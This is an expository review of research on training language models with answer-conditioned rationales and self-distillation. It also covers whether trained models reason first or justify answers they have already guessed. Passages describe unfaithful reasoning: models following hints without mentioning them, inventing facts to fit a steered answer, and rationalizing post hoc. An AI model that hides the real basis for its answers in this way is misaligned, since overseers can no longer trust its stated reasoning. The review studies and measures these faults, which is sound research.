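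The second column of numbers approximates RAVR's reward. It is higher for valid rationales, as Lin and colleagues emphasize, but among the invalid ones, those that visibly relied on the answer gained more than those that did not. On the 28 questions with both kinds of valid rationale, the visibly reliant ones also gained slightly more, though the difference could easily be chance. The reward seems to select for sound reasoning but not against reliance on the answer, which leaves the divergence term to discourage that reliance.

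The judge's limits are clearest in its post-hoc scores, which on the whole measure how bad the reasoning is and give little indication of whether the model started from the answer. GPT-5.1, the judge, rated how far each answer-conditioned rationale seemed reverse-engineered from the answer, with unsupported leaps. It also rated the model's 680 answer-blind attempts at the same questions, and gave them a higher average score, 3.78 against 3.17. Those attempts had all ended in wrong answers, so the model cannot have constructed them from the right one. Lin and colleagues found that some of them jumped to a conclusion and then justified it, while others switched between incompatible lines of thought. The judge did give the top score of 5 more often to answer-conditioned rationales, 15.9% against 4.0%, so it detected some blatant cases.

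### A teacher that scores every word

On-policy self-distillation avoids the problem of judging answer-conditioned text by not producing any. "On-policy" means that the model trains on text it has just written itself. The method has three steps:

1. The student sees only the question and writes a complete attempt.
2. The teacher, usually a frozen copy of the same model, receives the question, a correct solution and the student's text. At every position, it assigns a probability to each possible next token.
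3. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.

On-policy self-distillation gives the student feedback on every token of every attempt. With GRPO, each attempt gets a single reward, and the model learns nothing when every attempt fails. The student also practises on the kind of text it will write in use, so it can't pick up a sentence about the "ground truth" or an answer copied from the prompt.

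Suppose the student has to factor 8,051 and has just written "83 × 97 = 8,051." It might go straight to its conclusion with "So", or it might write "Wait, let me check". The teacher has the solution in its prompt and can already see that the product is right. With invented probabilities, the next word might look like this:

| Next word | Student, question only | Teacher, solution in view | Log of teacher's probability over student's |
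|---|---|---|---|
| So | 60% | 95% | +0.46 |
| Wait | 30% | 3% | −2.30 |
| Anything else | 10% | 2% | −1.61 |

Skipping checks makes sense for the teacher, since it already has the answer and checking would waste time. Training moves the student towards skipping them too. If the student came to check as rarely as the teacher, its chance of checking at least once over ten such points in a long solution would fall from 97% to 26%.

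Suppose the student has to factor 5,461 without a solution to consult, and it writes "67 × 83 = 5,461." The product is actually 5,561. If the student still stopped to check, it would find the mistake and go on to 43 × 127, but if it had learned to write "So" instead, it would give the wrong answer.

### Losses on long reasoning

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested the method on five thinking models, which reason at length before they answer. Each model trained on 15,000 mathematics problems while its teacher saw the full reference solutions. The models could write up to 4,096 tokens per attempt during training and up to 38,912 in the tests. The tests used 30 problems from each of three competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025). Kaur and colleagues trained every model three times and sampled 16 responses per problem.

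| Model | Before | After, mean of three runs | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 31.3% | −8.4 to −3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.6% | −8.1 to −3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −8.4 to −3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.1% | −6.4 to −1.3 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 59.8% | −3.1 to +0.2 |

All 15 runs ended with lower scores than the starting model, although the drop for OLMo is small enough to be chance. In a related experiment on a number puzzle, models tuned to follow instructions without long thinking improved slightly after self-distillation.

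The best evidence that the solution causes the harm comes from a comparison with a different teacher. Kaur and colleagues had the larger Qwen3-8B teach Qwen3-1.7B. The student's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher saw only the question, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher also saw the solution. Both students trained on short attempts of their own, so neither the token limit nor the scoring method can explain the difference.

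Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage than showing it the full solution. The trained models did worse than the originals only when they could think for around 32,000 tokens or more. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did as well or better. At the full length, their responses averaged 15,391 tokens, about a fifth shorter than the originals' 19,395.

RAVR's tests used response-length limits in the range where self-distillation looked harmless. On AIME 2024, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B scored 20.0% with RAVR's limit, and the best RAVR-trained version scored 29.2%. The untrained model scored 50.2% with the longer limit that Kaur and colleagues used. Without testing RAVR at the longer limit, we can't tell whether it makes the model reason better or only finish sooner.

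### Which words the teacher marks down

Kaur and colleagues looked for the cause at "forks", positions where several next tokens are plausible and may lead to different lines of reasoning. They counted a position as a fork if the teacher's most likely token had a probability below 25%. When the teacher's prompt contained the full solution instead of only the question, the median share of forks in a thinking model's text fell from about 8.3% to 3.5%. For an instruction-tuned model, it stayed near 6%. Peng and colleagues measured a similar fall in uncertainty as trajectory anchoring, but in self-distillation the student is trained to reproduce it.

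They then scored the same student text with both kinds of teacher. In an attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the informed teacher gave "But" a score of −1.96 and "wait" a score of −4.97. The second score means that the teacher assigned "wait" a probability about 140 times lower than the student did. In another attempt, which ended in a correct answer, one "but" scored −12.70. The uninformed teacher generally supported such words.

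An ideal teacher would discourage "wait" after a correct step and encourage it after a mistake. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested whether a teacher that sees the solution can tell the two cases apart. They took attempts containing a confirmed error and had Qwen3-4B continue from just after it. The model recovered 66.0% of the time without the solution and 88.5% with it. But when they asked models of three sizes whether the work so far was correct, the models that saw the solution flagged 13.0% to 25.5% of the passages that contained an error. The two larger models flagged fewer errors with the solution than without it.

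A model with the solution in its prompt can evidently follow it back to the right answer without noticing what went wrong. Qiu and Agarwal asked for explicit verdicts, which may differ from the preferences in a teacher's token probabilities. Still, the result makes it less likely that the teacher favors "wait" only when the student needs it.

The trained students wrote fewer of these words. In the experiment with the larger teacher, "wait" appeared 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens before training, 3.79 times after training with the uninformed teacher and 2.54 times after training with the informed one. The changes were smaller across the five self-distilled models, where the frequency per 1,000 tokens fell by about 17% for words such as "check" and "verify" and by less than 5% for words of hedging and backtracking.

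Kaur and colleagues say that these findings do not establish what caused the loss of accuracy. One of their results fits poorly with the idea that the student explores less. With 16 tries per problem, the informed teacher's student solved 61 of the 90 problems at least once, and the uninformed teacher's student solved 62. The informed teacher's student also gave more distinct answers per problem, 6.7 against 6.0. It could still find the right answers but was less likely to reach them on any one try, which would make sense if it had become worse at catching its mistakes.

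RAVR also makes models write "wait" less often, but Lin and colleagues consider this an improvement because they interpret it as less dithering. On one set of competition problems, the word appeared 13.6 times per response after RAVR and 16.9 times after GRPO. The model also used "alternatively" about 75% more often than after GRPO, so RAVR did not suppress every sign of exploration. We can't tell from word counts alone whether the missing checks were useful or redundant.

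### Why the answer's influence survives in answer-blind text

In self-distillation, the student trains only on text it wrote without seeing the answer. A developer who calculated ΔAFR for these texts would get zero, since there is no answer-conditioned version to compare, and neither a judge nor a careful reader could find any trace of the solution in them. The solution affects which of the student's own words training encourages by changing the weight given to each token, whereas in STaR the answer influences training through the text itself.

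The student can't learn the solutions this way except by memorizing them, because they differ from problem to problem and it never sees them. It has to make similar predictions in similar situations, so in effect it learns an average over many informed teachers. When the student picks a factor to try, one teacher favours 83, another 43 and a third 61, and these preferences mostly cancel out. But all of the teachers have the answers, so they all give "wait" a low probability. That preference survives the averaging, which makes confidence the easiest thing for the student to learn from them.

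*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how this confidence grows as the model sees more. The study gave a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model different amounts of help on 100 problems that it could sometimes solve, and counted how often it used ten words that signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

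| Help in the prompt | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the thinking behind it | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Seeing the final write-up barely changed how the model wrote, even though it usually led the model to the right answer, but seeing the full solution removed 95% of the words expressing doubt. The amount of detail in the prompt seems to matter more than whether the model can see the answer.

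Kim and colleagues then trained the model directly on 800 correct responses, written either unaided or with the full solution in view. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and to 20.2% after training on the others. The responses written with the solution in view were about one-sixth as long, so shorter reasoning may account for part of the loss. Self-distillation with the full solution also lowered the same model's AIME 2024 accuracy, by about 40% in relative terms, although that training included no text written with the solution in view.

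They also tested whether losing the words of doubt is harmful in itself, by running ordinary GRPO with a penalty on the ten words wherever they occurred, even in correct attempts. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. This is the only direct evidence that suppressing doubt causes some of the damage, and it is imperfect because penalizing words in the middle of correct work could disrupt the reasoning in other ways.

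Suppressing doubt does not always hurt performance. On chemistry questions, self-distillation beat GRPO and made responses much shorter. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the chemistry dataset having only six types of problem. A model that has seen many problems of the same type can follow a known procedure and rarely needs to reconsider. By contrast, their mathematics training set had about 14,000 different problems, and the tests contained new ones.

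### Replies and repairs

Many groups proposed explanations or repairs during 2026. Qiu and Agarwal questioned whether the reported gains from self-distillation came from the solution at all. Qwen3 models can run with long thinking on or off, and the largest gains in the study occurred when the teacher had it on and the student had it off. In that arrangement, Qiu and Agarwal compared teachers that saw the solution with teachers that saw only the problem. After 100 training steps, with thinking still off in the tests, the students of teachers that saw only the problem scored higher by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points for the three model sizes. Only the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance.

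Qiu and Agarwal call this pattern "reasoning arbitrage". The student benefits from predictions made in a stronger mode of the same model, and the solution either adds nothing or hurts. This may explain why early studies, which often had thinking switched off, found benefits that Kaur and colleagues did not. In one of their comparisons, Qwen3-4B lost about six points when it trained with thinking on and almost nothing when it trained with thinking off.

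When teacher and student both have thinking on, an uninformed teacher starts out identical to the student, so any change must come from the solution. In this setting, standard self-distillation left the three models 1.9 to 3.6 points below where they started, which supports the finding by Kaur and colleagues. A modified version, Purified OPSD, left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting point. It discounts the part of the teacher's preference that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the predictions of the original, uninformed model. The small gains show that a visible solution can improve this kind of training if something limits its influence.

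Other repairs restrict when the teacher's signal is used. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. They sampled large numbers of continuations from the branching points in a student's attempts to estimate which next tokens lead to correct answers. They then measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether the teacher pushed the student toward those tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B on yes-or-no reading questions, the teacher's guidance was only slightly helpful in attempts that failed (an average of 0.058) and almost useless in attempts that succeeded (0.001). These averages cover both teachers that saw a solution and larger models that did not.

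*DemoPSD* (2026) describes three methods that limit the teacher in different ways. HDPO uses the informed teacher only on "cliff" prompts, where every attempt fails. EGRSD adjusts the teacher's influence according to its uncertainty. In RLSD, the teacher sets only the size of each update, and the direction depends on whether the student's answer was correct. Under that rule, the teacher could reduce the credit given to "wait" in a successful attempt but couldn't penalize the word.

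A further option is to show the teacher less. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, ranks information by how far it presupposes the solution and treats a worked solution as riskier than more indirect help. The results from Kaur and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues fit this ranking. Kaur and colleagues also mention that the company Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2.5 with a teacher that saw only a short hint. But Armandpour and colleagues found no single best choice. A summary of a solution nearly doubled the quality of the teacher's guidance for a model with 1.7 billion parameters but slightly reduced it for one with 0.6 billion, which apparently needed the full steps.

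### Hints that the model outgrows

Rationale-guided policy optimization (RGPO), from Phan and colleagues, shows the model as little of the solution as it needs. It divides each reference solution into *N* pieces. On the first pass through the data, the model sees none of them. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model sees one more piece on the next pass, and if any attempt succeeds, it sees one fewer.

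With the hint in its prompt, the model writes a new solution in its own words. RGPO keeps this solution only if it earns a higher reward than all of the model's unaided attempts at that problem. It then removes the hint and trains the model to produce the solution from the question alone. The model never trains to imitate the text of the reference solution. RGPO also continues ordinary reinforcement learning on the unaided attempts.

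Giving hints on some attempts is worthwhile whenever a hint makes an attempt more likely to succeed. The schedule also withdraws the hints automatically. With *K* unaided attempts per problem, hints tend to shrink once each attempt's chance of success exceeds 1 − 2^(−1/*K*), which is about 16% for four attempts.

In the simulation where GRPO solved none of the hard problems, RGPO solved 99.5% of them, with an average of only 7.4 accepted solutions per run. Phan and colleagues had deliberately put errors in the reference solutions. Training directly on those solutions gave 12.8%, and RGPO did about as badly when it kept hinted solutions without checking whether they improved on the unaided attempts. On real problems, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8% over four mathematics tests after RGPO, compared with 19.7% after GRPO and 21.8% with the best earlier method that used hints.

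RGPO still trains on text that the model wrote with a hint in view, and it selects that text by its final answer. But if the hint stops short of the answer, a correct answer is stronger evidence of derivation than it is in STaR, because a model that has seen only the first half of a solution has to work out the rest and can't copy the answer to pass the filter.

That safeguard is weaker in the language-model experiment than the general description suggests. Training lasted three passes and the first used no hints, so *N* was 2 by the published schedule. The model would have seen half of the solution on the second pass and all of it on the third if it was still failing. On the hardest problems, RGPO therefore comes close to ordinary rationalization, except that the prompt contains a full worked solution instead of a bare answer. Comparing the solutions the model wrote after seeing half of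 the reference with those it wrote after seeing all of it would show how much of the benefit depends on withholding part of the reference.

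## Do trained models come to justify answers they have already chosen?

Answer-conditioned rationales are written with the answer available, but a model trained on them is not given the answer when it is used. One way the model could still produce similar text is to guess an answer first and then generate a rationale that supports it.

Suppose the question is whether the Tay or the Spey is longer. A writer who knows the answer might begin, "The Tay is the longest river in Scotland." A model producing this sentence from the question alone must choose a river by the second word, before it has compared their lengths. A writer who doesn't know the answer is more likely to write down both lengths, about 190 km and 170 km, and then compare them. That text could begin the same way whichever river was longer, so a model can learn to write it without guessing.

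The early-guess hypothesis is that training on answer-conditioned rationales teaches a model to settle on an answer before it reasons, and then to write text that supports it. Let *b*(*a* | *Q*) be the probability that the model initially gives to each possible answer *a*, and let *q*(*R* | *Q*, *a*) be the rationales that a writer would produce if told that *a* was correct. A model that imitates this writer, but has only its own guess to go on, will write a rationale *R* with probability

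*s*(*R* | *Q*) = ∑ *b*(*a* | *Q*) · *q*(*R* | *Q*, *a*),

where the sum covers the possible answers. Drawing an answer from *b* and then defending it gives exactly this distribution. If the model thinks the Tay is 70% likely to be longer, it will argue for the Tay 70% of the time, and the arguing does nothing to make it right more often.

The formula describes only the model's output, so a model that produces one word at a time could match the distribution without internally favouring either river until it reaches the word "Tay". The formula also matters less for rationales that barely depend on the answer, such as an addition scratchpad.

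The rival hypothesis is that the model learns usable steps from the rationales, then writes out similar steps on a new question and derives its answer from them. A rationale written with the answer in view can still contain a useful fact, such as that the Tay is Scotland's longest river, or a correct method, such as how to carry a digit. Both hypotheses could be true of one model, which might choose its answer first on easy questions and work it out on hard ones.

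### Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that a model can write its reasoning before its answer without the reasoning causing the answer. Researchers can look for a causal link by cutting the reasoning short (as Shen and colleagues did), removing it, inserting a mistake, or replacing it with filler, and then checking whether the answer changes.

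These interventions test different things. Removing the reasoning shows whether the model could have given the same answer without it. Replacing it with an argument for a different answer shows whether the model follows the written rationale. But a model that follows its rationale may still have chosen its answer before writing the rationale. It might guess an answer, write the guess into the last line, and then copy it from there. Swapping the rationale would change that model's answer, even though the original rationale only justified the guess.

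*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies a finer test to 16 models, removing one reasoning step at a time and also presenting single steps alone. On five of six tasks, 74% to 88% of the steps OpenAI's o4-mini wrote were necessary for its answer, and a single step was almost never enough to recover it. On medical questions, only 24% of the steps were necessary. Dependence on stated reasoning therefore varies widely between tasks, even within one model.

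### No direct test so far

No published study appears to have measured how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning both before and after training on rationales written with the answer in view. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) has the right design, testing models before and after further training by truncating their reasoning, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. But it trains them on ordinary datasets of mathematical, commonsense and medical questions.

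*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the closest study that uses rationales written with the answer in view. GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, saw each question with its correct answer and wrote a rationale. A three-billion-parameter T5 student then learned to write a rationale and an answer from the question alone, as in STaR.

Human annotators found that only 48% of the rationales for a set of yes-or-no questions supported the answer. Wang and colleagues raised this to 63% by favouring words to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability when its prompt contains the right answer than when it contains a wrong one. This method deliberately increases the visible answer's influence on the rationale, whereas Peng and colleagues try to reduce that influence. Students trained on the new rationales depended more on their own reasoning. When Wang and colleagues randomly replaced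 half the words in the students' rationales, accuracy fell further than it did for students trained on the teacher's ordinary rationales. The opposite would be expected if the visible answer's influence taught students to ignore their reasoning.

The result favours the rival hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out an early guess. Many of the teacher's rationales end by restating the answer, as in "Thus, someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries." A student could guess early, write its guess into a sentence like this, and then copy its final answer from that sentence. Damaging the sentence would then lower accuracy even if the argument before it had no effect on the answer.

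Wang and colleagues also had the teacher write rationales for wrong answers, and trained the student to give the wrong answer after such a rationale. This made the student's answers depend still more on its rationales, with little loss of accuracy. The training teaches a student to follow whatever rationale it has written, but doesn't affect how it produces that rationale.

A third comparison shows that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses its rationales. Students trained on explanations written by people were slightly more accurate than the others, but their answers depended little on their rationales. On CommonsenseQA, scrambling half the words in the rationales lowered their accuracy by only about one percentage point.

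Wang and colleagues did not train a student on answer-blind rationales, so their experiment can't show the effect of seeing the answer. Lee and colleagues have already trained copies of Qwen3-8B on data that differed only in whether the writer had seen the answer. Removing and replacing the reasoning of both copies, and of the untrained model, would test the hypothesis directly. If the hypothesis is right, the copy trained on answer-conditioned rationales should keep its answer more often than the others when its reasoning is removed. That copy does tend to state its answer earlier, but a model can also guess an answer without stating it.

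### A model trained to justify a given answer

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model to justify answers. They call it a "model organism", a model with a known fault that researchers can use to check whether their tests work.

Liu and colleagues started from OLMo-3-7B-Think and used three kinds of puzzle: finding the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected region in a grid. All three normally require written reasoning. Qwen3-4B, a different model, solved 15% to 18% of the puzzles without it and at least 92.5% with it. For each kind of puzzle, they trained one copy of OLMo on 5,000 examples with an ordinary prompt, and another with the correct answer added to the prompt.

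The test for post-hoc rationalization, called necessity, compares two probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its answer after its own reasoning, and *p*₀ the probability that it gives the same answer when told not to reason. Then

necessity = (log *p* − log *p*₀) / −(log *p* + log *p*₀).

The score is 0 if the reasoning makes no difference and approaches 1 if the answer would be very unlikely without it. For example, if the reasoning raises the answer's probability from 10% to 90%, the score is 0.91.

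On all three puzzles, necessity fell further from the starting model's level in the copy trained to justify answers than in the ordinary copy. The test therefore detected the fault that Liu and colleagues had built in. Two other tests, which reword the reasoning or replace it with reasoning about an unrelated puzzle, are meant for different faults, such as encoded reasoning or irrelevant filler.

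The necessity score needs this kind of comparison because its absolute value can mislead. If the probability rises only from 90% to 99%, the model hardly needed its reasoning, yet the score is still 0.83, nearly as high as in the example above.

A more serious limit is that the answer stayed in the prompt during the test, even when the model had to answer without reasoning. The model could copy it, as the tutor did in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. So the result shows that the test can detect unnecessary reasoning in a model that has been given the answer, but not whether the habit of justifying would persist once the answer is removed, as it is when STaR deletes the hint.

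Deleting the answer from these training prompts might not create a test of STaR either. According to the main description of the method, both copies trained on the same reasoning, so without the added answers their training sets would be identical. (An appendix gives a prompt that asks for "plausible reasoning for this answer", which suggests that the reasoning may have differed.) A test of STaR would use reasoning written with the answer in view, delete the answer from the prompt before training, and measure necessity on new puzzles given without their answers. These puzzles would suit that test well because a model that had learned to guess early would get most of them wrong.

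*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tracks a similar habit as it develops in a model trained on arithmetic with reinforcement learning. Each prompt included a hint, and 75% of the hints were correct. As training went on, the model followed wrong hints much more often but seldom mentioned them. A model that always copied the hint would score about 75% without being able to do the sums, so it would look fairly competent if judged only by accuracy. As in STaR's hint short-cutting, the model learned to use a hint that was still in the prompt when it answered.

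### Answers that exist before the reasoning

An unstated early guess would have to be present in the model's internal activity. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such guesses in five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four types of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

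A language model represents each position in a text as a list of numbers. Cox and colleagues recorded this list at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning starts. They averaged the lists from 500 training questions, separately for those the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no". The difference between the two averages is a direction, which they used as a probe. On a new question, a list that points further in this direction predicts that the model will answer "yes".

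They then took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models. The probe column shows how often the probe scored a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Task | Average accuracy gain from reasoning (points) | Probe | Answer changed, reasoning removed | Answer changed, reasoning replaced |
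|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 | 99–100% | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | −0.2 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 9.4 | 81–96% | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 | 69–88% | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe predicted answers almost perfectly on the two tasks where reasoning didn't help, and less well on the others. Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues conclude that these models often determine their answers before they start to reason.

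The anachronism results make it harder to choose between the two hypotheses. The models' answers were almost fully predictable before they reasoned, and removing the reasoning rarely mattered. But when Cox and colleagues supplied a wrong argument, every model followed it more than half the time. A model that has an early answer may therefore still give it up if the reasoning text supports a different one.

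The removal figures probably understate how much the models depend on reasoning, because a model guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would still keep its answer half the time. The results also conflict. On logical deduction, the three-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 83.2% of the time with reasoning and 72.4% without it. It should therefore lose at least 13% of its correct answers when it can't reason, but the removal test changed none of the 50. One possible reason is that the worked examples in the prompt still contained reasoning during the removal test, but not during the accuracy comparison. Cox and colleagues say this probably made the removal test easier.

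To find out whether the early signal affects the answer, the researchers added the probe direction to the model's activations as it wrote. This flipped answers more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. When pushed towards "yes" on a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, one model invented a fact to fit that answer, writing that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", and called an implausible sentence plausible. In another case, a model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were.

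Such clear cases were a minority. GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind a sample of 200 flipped answers. In 47, false facts supported the new answer, and in 40, the facts were true but the answer didn't follow from them. In 108, the facts were false and the answer didn't follow from them either, which looks more like confusion than justification. Cox and colleagues also kept adding the direction while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may come from pushing the model towards the word "yes" at the end instead of changing an earlier decision.

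The results were weaker for gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason at length. The probe worked well only on anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on any task. Most current systems also reason at length, so the findings about the older models may not apply to them.

Cox and colleagues did not train any of these models, so their study shows that early answers occur but not what causes them. The missing experiment therefore needs a measurement before training, because someone who tested a model only after training it on answer-conditioned rationales could easily blame the rationales for a tendency the model already had.

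### Models that imitate reasoning

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked models with different kinds of training to answer multiple-choice questions immediately, then let them reason and answer again. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned by imitating that model's reasoning, changed their answer 65% of the time. Models tuned to follow instructions did so 25% of the time, and models trained to reason through reinforcement learning did so 24% of the time.

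Learning to reason by imitation therefore doesn't necessarily produce a model that only defends its first answer. But these models imitated R1's own attempts at solving problems, so the result is evidence about rationales written without the answer in view. The distilled models were also much less certain at the start. On a question with five choices, a model that first guessed at random would change its answer about 80% of the time after working out the solution, so the 65% may partly reflect poor first guesses.

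Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added misleading cues to some prompts, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. In some cases a distilled model switched to that answer without acknowledging the remark. Its confidence in the answer often rose as it reasoned, rather than being high from the start, so the reasoning seems to have contributed to the switch even though it omitted the cue that prompted it. A rationale can evidently affect the answer and still be unfaithful. A model that guesses early could similarly grow more confident as it writes an argument for its guess.

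### Justifications that openly come second

In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) prompted models to give a final answer immediately and then justify it. Under the early-guess hypothesis, models already do this covertly. Here, the justification can't influence the answer because it comes afterwards, and a developer can stop the model before it writes the justification.

Accuracy still improved in 99 of 117 combinations of model and test, compared with asking for an answer alone. Most gains were under five percentage points, but a few were much larger. The nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's accuracy on the science questions in GPQA rose from 43.6% to 58.7%. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model asked to justify its answer prepares for the justification while it computes the answer. Asking for a summary or a confidence rating after the answer helped less than asking for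 reasons, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

They then trained ten models on justifications for about 3,500 mathematics problems. The models wrote most of this material themselves, with the correct answers in view, so it consisted of answer-conditioned rationales. Unlike STaR, this method leaves the answer in place before the rationale, and training adjusts the model only on the words of the justification:

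loss = −∑ log *P*(*cᵢ* | *x*, *y*, *c*₁ … *cᵢ₋₁*),

where *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *cᵢ* the *i*-th token of the justification. There is no gap between training and use in the order of the text, because in both cases the model has an answer before it starts to explain.

Although the models were trained only to write justifications, their answers improved. They beat plain answering in 82 of 90 comparisons and prompting without training in 66. On GPQA, Mistral-Small scored 40.2% with the prompt alone. Training on its own justifications raised the score to 45.2%, while training on a stronger model's justifications lowered it to 36.4%.

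Models do worse when they answer first and justify the answer afterwards than when they work the problem out. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to answer before explaining, got 35.8% of GSM8K's school word problems right, whereas the much smaller Qwen3-8B gets about 95% right when it reasons first. When the answer is wrong, the explanation that follows will presumably defend it, though a reader can at least see that the answer came first.

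*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) found a similar pattern in small student models. Students trained to give the answer before the rationale beat those trained on the opposite order in all nine combinations of student and dataset. Shuffling the words of the training rationales into nonsense lowered the accuracy of answer-first students by at most three points, but lowered that of rationale-first students by 25 to 54 points.

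That large drop suggests that a rationale written before the answer strongly affects it. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model guesses early and keeps its guess whatever it writes. But the drop doesn't show that the model normally gets its answer from the argument in its rationale, because having to write a paragraph of nonsense might disrupt the model either way.

### Learning from wrong reasoning

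A student can also learn to give correct answers after reasoning that doesn't support them. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models on questions about short texts. One question was where Morus Hasratyan worked during his time at Haigazian University. The correct reasoning first identifies the relation in time that the question is about, then cites the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

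For a second training set, a program replaced both steps with wrong ones but kept the correct answer. A Llama model trained on this set cited Hasratyan's job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then correctly named the museum. The table gives accuracy on new questions from three datasets.

| Questions and student | Trained on answers only | With correct reasoning | With wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
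| Events in time, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Events in time, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Events in time, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Web searches, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Web searches, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Short stories, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Short stories, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on wrong reasoning gave better results than training on correct reasoning in three of the seven rows. For Qwen3-1.7B on web searches, it raised accuracy by 17 points over training on answers alone. That gain alone does not show that the student learned to reason.

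Bhambri and colleagues infer that a student's accuracy is a poor guide to the correctness of its reasoning, and the results support this for simple questions about a text. Training on correct reasoning was clearly better than training on answers alone in only one row, so most of these tasks hardly needed correct reasoning. The training data also made accuracy a poor guide, because when every example pairs wrong reasoning with a right answer, the student can succeed only by finding the answer some other way.

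Answer-conditioned rationales sometimes contain a milder form of the same mismatch, as when the TRICE guide gave the correct answer after a calculation that contradicted it. Training on such examples could teach a student model that its answer doesn't have to follow from its reasoning. The early-guess hypothesis describes a different way for reasoning to go unused, since it concerns rationales that do support their answers. A developer could reduce the risk from mismatched examples by discarding rationales whose steps lead to a different result.

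Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained student models on solutions with wrong final answers. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on human-written solutions, 38% on a larger model's correct solutions and 40% on the larger model's wrong ones. On MATH, the scores were 17%, 23% and 19%, in the same order. These are the best scores from each training run, so they are probably slightly high, and the GSM8K comparison used only 594 examples of each kind.

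Chandra and colleagues give two reasons. Text from a related model is easier for the student to learn from than human writing, and a solution with a wrong answer may still contain mostly sound steps. To support the first, they had the larger model reword the human solutions, which raised the MATH score from 17% to 20%. For the second, they inspected ten solutions with wrong answers and ten with correct answers from the larger Gemma model. Six of the wrong-answer solutions had only minor faults, and four of the correct-answer solutions were fundamentally flawed.

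The content of the reasoning still mattered. When Chandra and colleagues trained the same student on completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, its MATH score fell from 12% before training to 8%. In Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, students scored 34% to 38% after training on correct solutions and 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones. These results suggest that students do learn the exact steps, which matter in such a game.

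### What a gain in accuracy leaves open

Training on rationales can therefore raise accuracy without making the model's answers depend on the reasons it writes. The training may improve the model's first guess, as it did in *Post-Reasoning*, or teach the model which answers a dataset tends to contain. A student model may also learn sound steps from a solution whose overall argument fails.

This weakens the case that STaR's rationales affected its answers. The evidence was that GPT-J scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA with rationales and 60.0% after training on answers alone, but some of that gain could have come from a better first guess. Zelikman and colleagues could have checked by having the trained model answer the same questions without writing a rationale. If it still scored about 72%, the rationales would have been largely unnecessary. A score near 60% would suggest that the gain depended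 on writing them, but the researchers would still have to remove and replace rationales to find out whether the model was using the argument or copying a guess from its last line.
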